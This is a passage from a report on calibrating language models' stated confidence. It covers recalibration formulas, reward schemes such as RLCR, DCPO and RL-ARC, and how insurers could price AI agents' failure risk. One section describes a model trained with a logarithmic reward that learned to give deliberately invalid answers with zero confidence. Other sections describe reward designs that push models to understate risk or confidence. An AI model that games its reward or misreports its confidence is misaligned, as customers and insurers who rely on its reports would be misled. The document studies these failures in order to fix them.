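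Some of the damage from post-training looks correctable by rescaling the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues' single temperature adjustment worked on three tests, although they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause damage that this adjustment couldn't fix. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used pretrained models to guide adjustments to the confidence of post-trained ones. This cut GPT-4o's expected calibration error from 21.2 to 7.0 points, and that of a post-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 25.2 to 5.4.

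AUROC is a better check than ECE of whether the information survived, because ECE can fall even when the scores no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 with confidence scores and an ordinary reward model, its AUROC on science questions fell from 0.61 to 0.50, so the written scores lost what little information they had carried about which answers were wrong. The GPT coding assessor described earlier had a similar problem, though the cause may have been different. After recalibration, an insurer could have used its reports to price the whole batch of tasks but not individual tasks.

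A model's token probabilities can also retain information that its stated confidence has lost. If an agent reports "98% confident" on every job, but its token probabilities still separate routine migrations from difficult ones, its developer could rescale those probabilities and report the result. A customer who sees only the stated 98% can't make that correction.

### Where post-training does little harm

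Some kinds of post-training, such as supervised fine-tuning, keep the logarithmic score. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers in much the same way as it learned to predict text. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the pretrained version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

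Even preference training doesn't have to worsen calibration. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) tested a variant of DPO with an added setting that keeps the model from concentrating too much on the preferred answers. Ordinary DPO left the model less calibrated than it was after pretraining. With the setting at a higher value, the model was better calibrated than the pretrained model on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and about as accurate as with ordinary DPO.

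Post-training sometimes harms calibration less in larger models. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the ECE of the answer letters after post-training was 17 points for the small Llama and 11 for the large one, 24 and 14 for Qwen, and 42 and 25 for Gemma. The written percentages did not show this pattern, and Qwen's were slightly worse calibrated in the larger model. Post-training added 5 points to the large Llama's letter-based ECE and 36 to the small Gemma's, so a correction fitted to one model could be badly wrong for another.

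Calibration can also improve in newer generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) examined answers to medical licensing questions to which the models had assigned an average probability of about 96%. GPT-4 got 93% of these answers right, while GPT-3.5 got only 55%. The comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the models. Among pretrained models, Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration when the models answered directly.

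Recent post-trained models can be well calibrated on suitable questions, as the trivia results showed, and more reasoning improved the GPT-5 family's calibration up to a point. But reasoning can also make a model underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason through grade-school math problems 50 times each. The most common answer was almost always right, but so many attempts disagreed with it that the models looked much less certain than they should have been.

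## Training and recalibrating models to report accurate probabilities

The easiest way to repair a model's risk estimates is recalibration, which corrects the numbers afterward without changing the model. The hosting firm would collect past reports and their outcomes, fit a formula that converts reported risks into observed failure rates, and apply it to new reports. This works only if the reported risks differ between safe and risky jobs. If they don't, someone has to retrain the model or find the missing information elsewhere.

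### Fitting a formula to past outcomes

The two most common formulas use log odds. A probability p has log odds of ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and negative below it. Temperature scaling divides the reported log odds by a constant τ, while Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope a and adds a shift b:

- temperature scaling: corrected log odds = reported log odds / τ
- Platt scaling: corrected log odds = a × reported log odds + b

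In both cases, the firm picks the constants that would have given its past reports the best logarithmic score.

Suppose an agent reports a 0.67% risk for routine migrations and 6% for difficult ones, when the true risks are 2% and 18%. In log odds, it reports −5.00 and −2.75 instead of −3.89 and −1.52. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by a and adds b, corrects both reports with a = 1.055 and b = 1.386. Tripling the reported probabilities would also work here, but it would turn 40% into 120%, while log odds always convert back to a probability between 0 and 100%. Temperature scaling, which only divides the log odds by τ, can't correct both reports because the routine ones need τ = 1.29 and the difficult ones τ = 1.81. A temperature above 1 moves every report toward 50%, so it suits a model whose probabilities are too extreme in both directions. If the agent is too optimistic about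 everything, Platt scaling is a better fit because the shift b can raise every reported risk.

Isotonic regression is a more flexible option that fits a step function that never falls as the reported probability rises. On math questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that it often reduced calibration error more than Platt scaling. However, if the data contain only a few failures, the steps could easily reflect chance.

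None of these formulas can improve the ranking of jobs. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to 22 combinations of model and task, and the slope was positive every time, so the scaling never changed the order of the cases.

The firm can improve the ranking by adding its own information. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes a separate Platt correction for each cluster of similar cases. If the agent reports 2% for every migration, the firm could likewise leave that figure alone for routine migrations and raise it to 18% for difficult ones. The distinction would come from the firm's records rather than from the agent, and the firm would need enough past failures in each group.

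### When the correction stops working

A correction fitted to one kind of work can make reports on another kind worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two temperatures on multiple-choice exam questions, one fitted to similar questions and the other to a general question-answering dataset. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

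| Model | Uncorrected | Fitted to similar questions | Fitted to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 25.1 |
| Vicuna | 5.8 | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral | 33.5 | 5.6 | 27.4 |

The temperature fitted on the general dataset improved calibration for two models and worsened it for the other two. Jin and colleagues also trained the models to make less extreme predictions. For Llama, this reduced the ECE to 10.5 points without any exam questions in the training data, but it lowered accuracy by 2 points. When similar questions were available, adjusting the temperature worked far better than the training, with an ECE of 2.2 points compared with 17.5.

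For the hosting firm, a change in the mix of jobs is easier to handle than a change in the model. If half of its migrations become difficult instead of a quarter, the overall failure rate rises from 6% to 10%. A flat 6% is now too low, but separate reports of 18% for difficult migrations and 2% for the rest are still right. The firm can also give more weight to past difficult migrations when it refits the formula. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this kind of reweighting works only if similar cases still fail as often as before and the old records include every kind of case that now occurs. A new model version can break the first condition, because migrations that it rates at 2% might fail 1% of the time or 10%, and the firm can find out which only from new outcomes.

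### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can instead train the model to give better estimates. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually rewards only right answers. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence q. Its reward is

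correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The model's expected reward is highest when the probability it states, q, equals its actual chance of being right, p. That reward is p², which rises with p, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases it.

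The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes p − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that peaks at 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence involves no uncertainty, so it earns 0. An honest attempt is expected to earn less than 0 whenever p is below about 0.65.

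| Chance of being right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic reward, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a migration would earn more by deliberately ruining it and reporting that it was certain to fail, and that report would be perfectly calibrated.

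Damani and colleagues produced this behavior in a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic reward soon gave the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. The one trained with the Brier reward kept guessing, was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 2 points. The logarithmic version did not behave this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, though it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%).

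A developer could still use the logarithmic score, which penalizes underestimates of rare failures more heavily, by limiting the range of reported probabilities and increasing the reward for a right answer. Damani and colleagues' proof implies that if reported probabilities must stay between 0.1% and 99.9%, a right answer has to be worth at least 6.9 points instead of 1.

### How far the improvement carries over

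On HotpotQA, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an ECE of 3 points after RLCR, compared with 37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was less than 1 point lower. RLCR also raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, which a recalibration formula can't do. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 9 even without the analysis.

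On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the ECE was 21 points with RLCR and 46 with ordinary training. RLCR's AUROC was 0.68, almost as high as on HotpotQA, so the model could still rank its answers by how likely they were to be correct. But an average error of 21 points is far too large for an insurer that has to tell a 2% risk from a 6% risk.

Wu and colleagues found a larger gap between ranking and level. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems, using the same reward as RLCR, and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Training raised its AUROC on SimpleQA from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was still 46 points, down from 82. Wu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill, which seems right for how the model ranks its answers but not for the level of confidence it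 reports.

They also tried Kalai and colleagues' proposal to specify in each question how confident the model must be before it answers. In preliminary experiments, the model refused to answer about equally often at every required confidence level.

Another approach is to train a separate model to judge the answers. Damani and colleagues' best classifier had an ECE of 7 points on HotpotQA, close to RLCR's 3, but its AUROC on other questions was only 0.58. On math problems, it ranked answers better than RLCR (0.78 against 0.67), but again did worse on other questions (0.55 against 0.60). A hosting firm that only migrates databases might prefer the separate classifier, but a developer whose model does many kinds of work has more reason to use RLCR.

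### Separating the confidence from the answer

The loss of accuracy from RLCR varies. In tests by Ma and colleagues, average accuracy on five sets of math problems was 60.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.5% after RLCR. They prove that accuracy and calibration conflict if a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident when it is right. Training can then reduce average confidence by making high-confidence answers less common, even though those answers are more often right.

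DCPO trains a model's reasoning and answer only on whether the answer is right, and its stated confidence only on whether that confidence is accurate. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 13 points, compared with 14 for RLCR and 37 for ordinary training. Its main advantage over RLCR was therefore better accuracy. On two sets of programming problems, DCPO's ECE was still 22 and 27 points. The main experiments tested math-trained models on math and code-trained models on code, so they don't show whether the calibration carries over to other kinds of problems.

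DCPO's confidence reward also has a flaw, because the model does best by reporting no risk when the true risk of failure is below about 8%. The reward penalizes the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and a target, which mixes the current attempt's result with the success rate over eight attempts at the same problem. This penalty is lowest on average when the model reports the median target. If the true risk is 6%, all eight attempts succeed 61% of the time, so the median target is 100%. Squaring the difference would remove this incentive, because the best report would then be the average target, which equals the true chance of success.

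*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second confidence score, for its reasoning. If the answer is right, the model loses points for any gap between the two scores. If the answer is wrong, it loses points for the confidence it stated in its reasoning. With Llama 8B, accuracy on math was 59.5% after ordinary training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC. RL-ARC also had the lowest ECE of the three on both math and other subjects.

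However, the extra penalties reward the model for understating its confidence. If both penalties had a weight of 1, for example, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best by stating 40%. Understating confidence may help offset overconfidence on unfamiliar questions, but an insurer would need to correct for it on familiar ones.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced ConfTuner, which trains models to report accurate confidence without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and then assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100 that it could write as its confidence. ConfTuner computes the Brier score that each number would receive, averages the scores, weighted by the model's probabilities, and adjusts the model to lower the average. The average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The researchers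 trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others.

The table compares the ECE before and after each method. For RLCR, DCPO and RL-ARC, the "before" figure is from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For ConfTuner, it is from the original model.

| Method and model | ECE on training subject, before and after | ECE on other subjects, before and after |
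|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 37 → 3 | 46 → 21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B, math (Damani and colleagues) | 26 → 10 | 49 → 25 |
| DCPO, Qwen3-8B, math (Ma and colleagues) | 37 → 13 | no result |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B, math (Lee and Lee) | 32 → 15 | 48 → 17 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA (Li and colleagues) | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral 8B, HotpotQA (Li and colleagues) | 68 → 10 | 38 → 21 |
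| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Li and colleagues) | 63 → 42 | 31 → 25 |

Every method reduced the error, but between 13 and 25 points remained on other subjects. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may respond differently to this training.

With these methods, the model states its confidence after it has reasoned, but a customer deciding whether to go ahead with a migration needs an estimate before the work starts. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after it reasons. On GPQA and TriviaQA, two question sets outside the training data, it had a lower ECE than the best method in which the model states its confidence only once.

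### Training agents on their own outcomes

An agent's report should give the chance that the whole job succeeds, which may depend on steps it hasn't taken yet. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state this chance at every step of tasks from ALFWorld (simulated household chores), TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online store). The reward at each step was based on the Brier score of the model's stated confidence against the attempt's final outcome.

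The first experiments used recordings of earlier attempts. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose in all three settings, but part of the increase came from how long an attempt had run. Failing agents tend to keep going, so reaching a late step is a sign of failure. Hathidara measured how well the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output predicted success without the stated confidence, then removed the influence of both from the confidence.

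| Setting | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Steps and output length alone | Trained confidence without their influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three settings, steps and length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence. Still, removing their influence left roughly 70% of the trained confidence's advantage over chance in ALFWorld, 80% in TextWorld and 90% in WebShop. The WebShop figures are very uncertain because they rest on only about 20 successful steps.

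The untrained model's token probabilities already contained much of this information. A measure of how spread out they were had an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, higher than that of the trained confidence, and 0.67 and 0.81 in the other two settings. After training, the measure's AUROC fell below 0.5 in TextWorld and WebShop. A developer with access to token probabilities should therefore test how informative they are before doing this kind of training, which may make them uninformative.

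Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. The ECE over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that it rarely succeeded, since its average stated confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. On the first three steps, where the step count doesn't help predict success, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

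The agent got better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, which is mainly what a customer or insurer needs when setting terms before a migration. An engineer deciding whether to stop a migration halfway needs to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, and the agent didn't improve at that. In TextWorld, the agent did improve at comparing early steps of attempts at the same task, but Hathidara couldn't establish that the confidence reward was the cause.

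### Choosing a method

The hosting firm can't retrain a commercial model without access to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It can instead recalibrate the model's reports or train a smaller open model to judge the work. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train such a model to estimate confidence in answers from GPT-4o, which outsiders can't retrain. The developer has the weights but may never learn whether a customer's migration failed, so training the commercial model on real outcomes would require the firm to share its records.

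Training also requires far more outcomes than fitting a formula with one or two constants. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions and sampled 32 responses to each. Hathidara's live training took 2,880 attempts, six for each task drawn. The firm can't migrate a customer's live database six times to see how often the migration fails, so it would have to practice on copies. Copies can reveal missing records but not every problem that appears once real customers use the database.

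If outcomes arrive late, the firm can temporarily use a method that doesn't need them. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits its estimates to how often a model's repeated answers agree. When the test questions were in different languages from the fitting questions, the method's calibration error was 8 points, compared with 14 for raw token probabilities. Like other measures of agreement, the method can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time.

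Rare failures make both recalibration and training harder. The survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites a finding that 50 labeled cases from a new kind of work restore most of a model's calibration, because the model's ranking of cases by risk carries over better than the level of its estimates. But at a 6% failure rate, 50 migrations produce only three failures on average. About one time in five, they produce one or none, so the firm would see no reason to correct the agent's 2% estimate. The Brier reward used in training also gives the agent little incentive to be accurate, since reporting 2% instead of 6% lowers its reward by only 0.0016 points on average, while a successful migration adds a whole point.

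To estimate a 6% failure rate to within a third of its value with 95% confidence, the firm needs about 540 migrations, of which about 32 would fail. At a 0.1% rate, it needs about 35,000 migrations, with about 35 failures. A firm that does 100 migrations a month would need more than five months to reach 540, plus 30 days for the last failures to come to light. If its supplier replaces the model twice a year, the firm will never have enough outcomes to recalibrate the current version this precisely.

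## Turning a reported probability into a price

An insurer that takes over the risk of a failed migration charges the expected loss plus a loading for its running costs, its profit and the capital it keeps in reserve for bad years:

premium = probability × loss × (1 + loading)

Suppose the insurer covers the whole $50,000 loss and uses a 30% loading. The table shows what it would charge at different risk estimates and how it would fare on average if the true risk is 6%.

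| Probability used | Expected loss | Premium | Insurer's average result per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,000 | $1,300 | −$1,700 |
| 4% | $2,000 | $2,600 | −$400 |
| 6% | $3,000 | $3,900 | +$900 |

If the insurer believes the agent's reported 2%, it collects $1,300 and pays out $3,000 on average, so it loses $1,700 a job, or $1.7 million over 1,000 jobs. The 30% loading is calculated from the same wrong estimate, so it adds only $300 when it should add $900. With that loading, the insurer needs an estimate of at least 4.6% to break even. The hosting firm needed about 540 migrations to estimate the failure rate to within a third, but if that estimate were a third too low, it would be 4% and the insurer would still lose money.

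A larger loading leaves more room for error. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that insurers typically aim to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums in claims, whereas a 30% loading implies paying out 77%. An insurer that aimed for 50% would charge $6,000 for a 6% risk. If it used the 2% report, it would charge $2,000 and still lose an average of $1,000 a job.

### When many jobs fail together

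Even if the insurer has the right probability for every job, it needs enough money to pay claims in years when more jobs fail than expected. At $3,900 each, 1,000 jobs bring in $3.9 million, enough to pay for 78 failures, compared with the 60 expected. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.06 × 0.94), or about 7.5, and claims exceed premiums in about one year in 100.

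If the failures of any two jobs have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 999ρ. Even a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance by 51 and raises the standard deviation to about 54.

| 1,000 jobs at 6% | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 60 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 7.5 | 54 |
| Chance that claims exceed premiums | 1% | 28% |
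| Claims in a 1-in-100 year | $3.9 million | $12 million |

The last two figures for correlated failures assume that the failure rate varies from year to year according to a beta distribution, a common choice. To survive a 1-in-100 year, the insurer would need about $8.1 million on top of its premiums. If keeping that capital available costs 10% a year, it adds $810 to the cost of each job, which is nearly all of the $900 loading.

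A faulty model update could easily produce a correlation this large. Suppose 4.8% of migrations fail in a normal year, but there is a 5% chance each year of an update that raises the rate to 29%. The long-run average is still 6%, and the correlation is about 0.05. In a normal year, the insurer pays for about 48 failures and keeps $1.5 million of its premiums. In a bad year, it pays for about 290 and loses more than $10 million. There is a 77% chance that its first five years are all normal, in which case it would appear from its own records to be charging too much.

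Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem of correlated failures. If failures were independent, growing from 1,000 jobs to 10,000 would cut the standard deviation of the failure rate from 0.75 to 0.24 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.05 between failures, it stays at about 5.3 points. Xu and colleagues give the general result for a shock with probability q that hits every customer at once. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the average claim with the shock and without it.

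Insuring many different firms may not help much either, because their agents often run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. They point out that employees can also fall for scams, but no single update changes all employees at once. If a new model version understates its risks, it does so in its reports for every policyholder using it, so the errors add up instead of canceling out.

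Xu and colleagues tested whether pricing individual jobs more accurately would be enough to keep an insurer solvent. In their simulated portfolio, prices based on the customer, the task and the agent's logged actions were off by $569 on average, compared with $17,700 for a flat price per product. But premiums still didn't cover claims and costs unless they included an extra charge for the most expensive cases. Premiums were sufficient 23.8% of the time with a small extra charge and 79.8% of the time with a larger one, though fewer customers bought at the higher prices. The simulations allowed no outside capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves), so a real insurer would do somewhat better.

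Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. The exclusion would protect the insurer from the bad update, but the hosting firm's customer would lose cover in the year they are most likely to need it. The exclusion would also be hard to apply. To decide whether the model or the hosting firm was at fault for a lost table, a claims adjuster might have to rerun the agent's instructions on the bare model, which is possible only if the firm kept detailed logs.

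### Who buys at a flat price

A flat premium of $3,900 is right for the average migration, but customers with routine migrations, whose 2% risk warrants a premium of $1,300, have little reason to pay it. Adverse selection occurs when customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does, so low-risk customers decline to buy and high-risk ones stay.

Each price increase can make the problem worse. Once only the 250 customers with difficult migrations are left, the insurer has to raise the price to $11,700 to match their 18% risk. If half of these customers have a 10% risk and the other half 26%, the lower-risk half expect to lose $5,000 each, and many would rather bear that themselves than pay $11,700. If they all leave, the price has to rise to $16,900 for the last 125. The other 875 end up without insurance, although the insurer could have covered each of them profitably at a price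 that matched their risk.

Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. Under a flat price, customers with low exposure overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial firms received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-exposure customers then left, and the premium rose toward the cost of insuring the financial firms.

Insurers can't easily see differences in risk between AI systems from outside. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that offer financial advice. The agents may look alike on an application form, but their risks are very different if only one has reliable filters and a person supervising it. Trout and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability. The results varied widely, apparently because the developers had installed different safeguards.

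An agent's risk reports would help the insurer distinguish between customers, but only if the insurer sees the reports. If only the hosting firm has them, it could insure just the jobs that the agent rates as risky. At the flat price, the insurer would receive $3,900 for each of these jobs and pay out $9,000 on average. The firm could do this even if the reports were uncalibrated, as long as they ranked the risky jobs above the safe ones. The insurer can protect itself by asking for the same reports or by requiring the firm to insure every migration.

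### Where insurers get the probability

The July 2026 blueprint by Trout and colleagues contains a detailed proposal for pricing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the work, would profit from a larger market for AI insurance, as would the insurers and brokers that employ some of the co-authors, including QBE, Generali and Aon. Their formula is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

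Severity is the cost of a failure, and exposure is the amount of work the agent does. The next three terms adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that many customers fail together (accumulation). For the hosting firm, the first three terms are $50,000 × 6% × 1,000 = $3 million. Suppose the firm gets a 20% discount for running trial migrations, and the insurer then adds 25% for accumulation. These two adjustments cancel out. If the margin is 23% of the premium, the premium is about $3.9 million, the same as with a 30% loading. The margin has to cover the insurer's running costs as well as its profit, since the formula has no other term for them.

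Underwriters usually assess customers with a questionnaire, but Trout and colleagues find that applicants often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose. A questionnaire also describes the firm on one day of the year, while models and their weaknesses change from month to month. Underwriters may also be too trusting. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another, only one business in five said it had mature controls over autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap is only suggestive.

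The tests that Trout and colleagues prefer have different roles in the formula. Performance evaluations supply the probability. If 30 of 500 practice migrations failed, for example, the insurer would start from 6%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. In red teaming, testers try to make the agent do damage, which helps to estimate how large a loss could get. Benchmarks allow rough comparisons between models but are too general for pricing a particular system. When several agents work together, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others contain the error or spread it.

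Because AI changes quickly, tests have an advantage over loss records. They measure the current system, while records of past claims would average over many firms and over models that nobody uses anymore. Insurers could also charge less for good safeguards without knowing exactly how much each one reduces losses. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

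Trout and colleagues propose measuring exposure by a company's actual use of AI, which the model's developer could report to the insurer, instead of by the usual measures, such as revenue. If one hosting firm runs 50 migrations a year and another with the same revenue runs 5,000, both would pay the same premium under revenue-based pricing.

In this formula, the probability comes from tests and loss data, not from the agent's own estimate. Xu and colleagues also avoid asking a model and calculate the risk from the agent's log with fixed rules. Individual insurers could still be using agents' stated probabilities in their own formulas. There is a reasonable way to do so even when the reports are too low. The insurer can take the overall level from tests and use the reports only to divide it among the jobs:

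premium for a job = 1.3 × $50,000 × reported risk × (tested failure rate / average reported risk)

For the agent that reports 0.67% for routine migrations and 6% for difficult ones, the formula triples every report and gives the right prices, $1,300 and $11,700. For an agent that reports 2% for every job, it would give a flat price of $3,900, so the insurer would be no worse off than without the reports. But the method works only if the reports rank the jobs correctly. The software-writing agents described earlier barely managed that, so prices based on their reports would vary from job to job mostly at random.

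Some insurers also sell performance warranties, which pay out if a system does worse than an agreed standard. The payout depends on the overall failure rate, so the seller doesn't need a probability for each job but does need to know how failures are correlated. Suppose a warranty pays if more than 80 of the 1,000 migrations fail. The chance of a payout is less than 1% if failures are independent, but about 27% with a correlation of 0.05 and the same beta distribution. Trout and colleagues expect warranties to make up a shrinking share of AI cover.

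### Pricing with a deposit: the Agentic Risk Standard

An insurer can also reduce its losses by making the operator put up some of its own money. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of payment rules, the Agentic Risk Standard, that includes such a deposit. The researchers work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and other organizations, including t54.ai, a company that publishes software for the standard.

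Under the standard, a third party holds the agent's fee and releases it only once the work has passed a check. If the job puts the customer's own money at risk, the customer can also buy insurance. The insurer estimates the probability of failure, p̂, and asks the operator for collateral, a deposit that the operator forfeits if a covered failure occurs. For a job with an amount M at stake, the simulated insurer uses these formulas:

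- share of the amount to deposit: σ = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(p̂ − m)))
- collateral = σ × M
- premium = p̂ × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)

Here m is the estimated risk at which the operator has to deposit half the amount, s sets how sharply the requirement rises around that point, and λ is the loading. The premium covers only the part of the loss that the collateral doesn't. The table applies the formulas to a job with $50,000 at stake, using m = 20%, s = 10 and λ = 30%.

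| Estimated risk | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7,100 | $1,100 |
| 6% | $9,900 | $3,100 |
| 18% | $22,500 | $6,400 |
| 50% | $47,600 | $1,500 |

The riskiest job has a lower premium than the 6% job because the operator bears nearly all of the loss. The collateral also reduces the damage from a wrong estimate, but only slightly. If the insurer estimates the risk at 2% when it is really 6%, it charges about $1,100 for an expected cost of about $2,600, so it still loses nearly $1,500 a job on average.

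The simulation represents a poor estimate with two error rates. The insurer misses a fraction fn of the failures and raises a false alarm on a fraction fp of the sound jobs, so that

p̂ = p × (1 − fn) + (1 − p) × fp.

An insurer that trusts a report of 2% for a 6% risk makes the same error as one that misses two-thirds of failures and never raises a false alarm. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make the estimate much too high. If the insurer catches every failure but has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it estimates the 6% risk at 10.7%, so the operator of a fairly safe agent has to deposit more and the customer has to pay more.

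Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure risk of 15%. Customers used noisy memories of 100 past jobs to judge whether insurance was worth the price, and bought it if they thought it was. Operators became less willing to post collateral as the requirement rose. In the first three rows of the table, the insurer knows the true risk of every job, and in the last row it misses every failure.

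| Insurer | Customers who choose insurance | Reduction in customers' losses | Insurer's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no loading | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| Accurate, 60% loading | not stated | not stated | 9,431 |
| Accurate, 100% loading | 12.6% | 24% | positive |
| Misses every failure, no loading | 82.0% | up to 91% | −67,483 |

In Hua and colleagues' model, an accurate insurer with no loading breaks even on average, so the small deficit in the first row is due to chance. The deficit isn't evidence, as they suggest, that a premium without a loading can't cover the largest losses, but it does show that such an insurer has no cushion against bad luck. In the more informative last row, the insurer with the worst estimates attracted the most customers and protected them best, until it ran out of money. An insurer that relied on an agent's 2% reports could likewise mistake its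 rapid growth for success.

The collateral also prevented some failures. In the runs with an accurate insurer, the failure rate was 12% to 23% lower than without insurance, because some operators of risky agents refused to post the deposit and the customer then canceled the job. But the results depend on assumptions that Hua and colleagues chose for illustration and did not fit to real data. The simulation also draws each failure independently, so it leaves out cases where a faulty update makes many agents fail at once, which could bankrupt an insurer even if its estimates were right on average. Hua and colleagues regard estimating the risk as the bottleneck, since the payment rules are comparatively easy to write.

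### New policies and new exclusions

So far, insurers have been quicker to exclude AI from existing policies than to sell new ones that cover it. Since January 2026, standard wording from the Insurance Services Office has let US insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusion forms. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's work, and that most customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered.

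Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports a similar warning from Erin Kenneally that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI, so she has a commercial interest in that gap. Hinton also reports that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, cyber insurers' discounts for those controls would be a poor guide to pricing AI.

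Insurance brokers worry that AI exclusions are too broad. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that a blanket exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market split over coverage with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could also lead to disputed claims.

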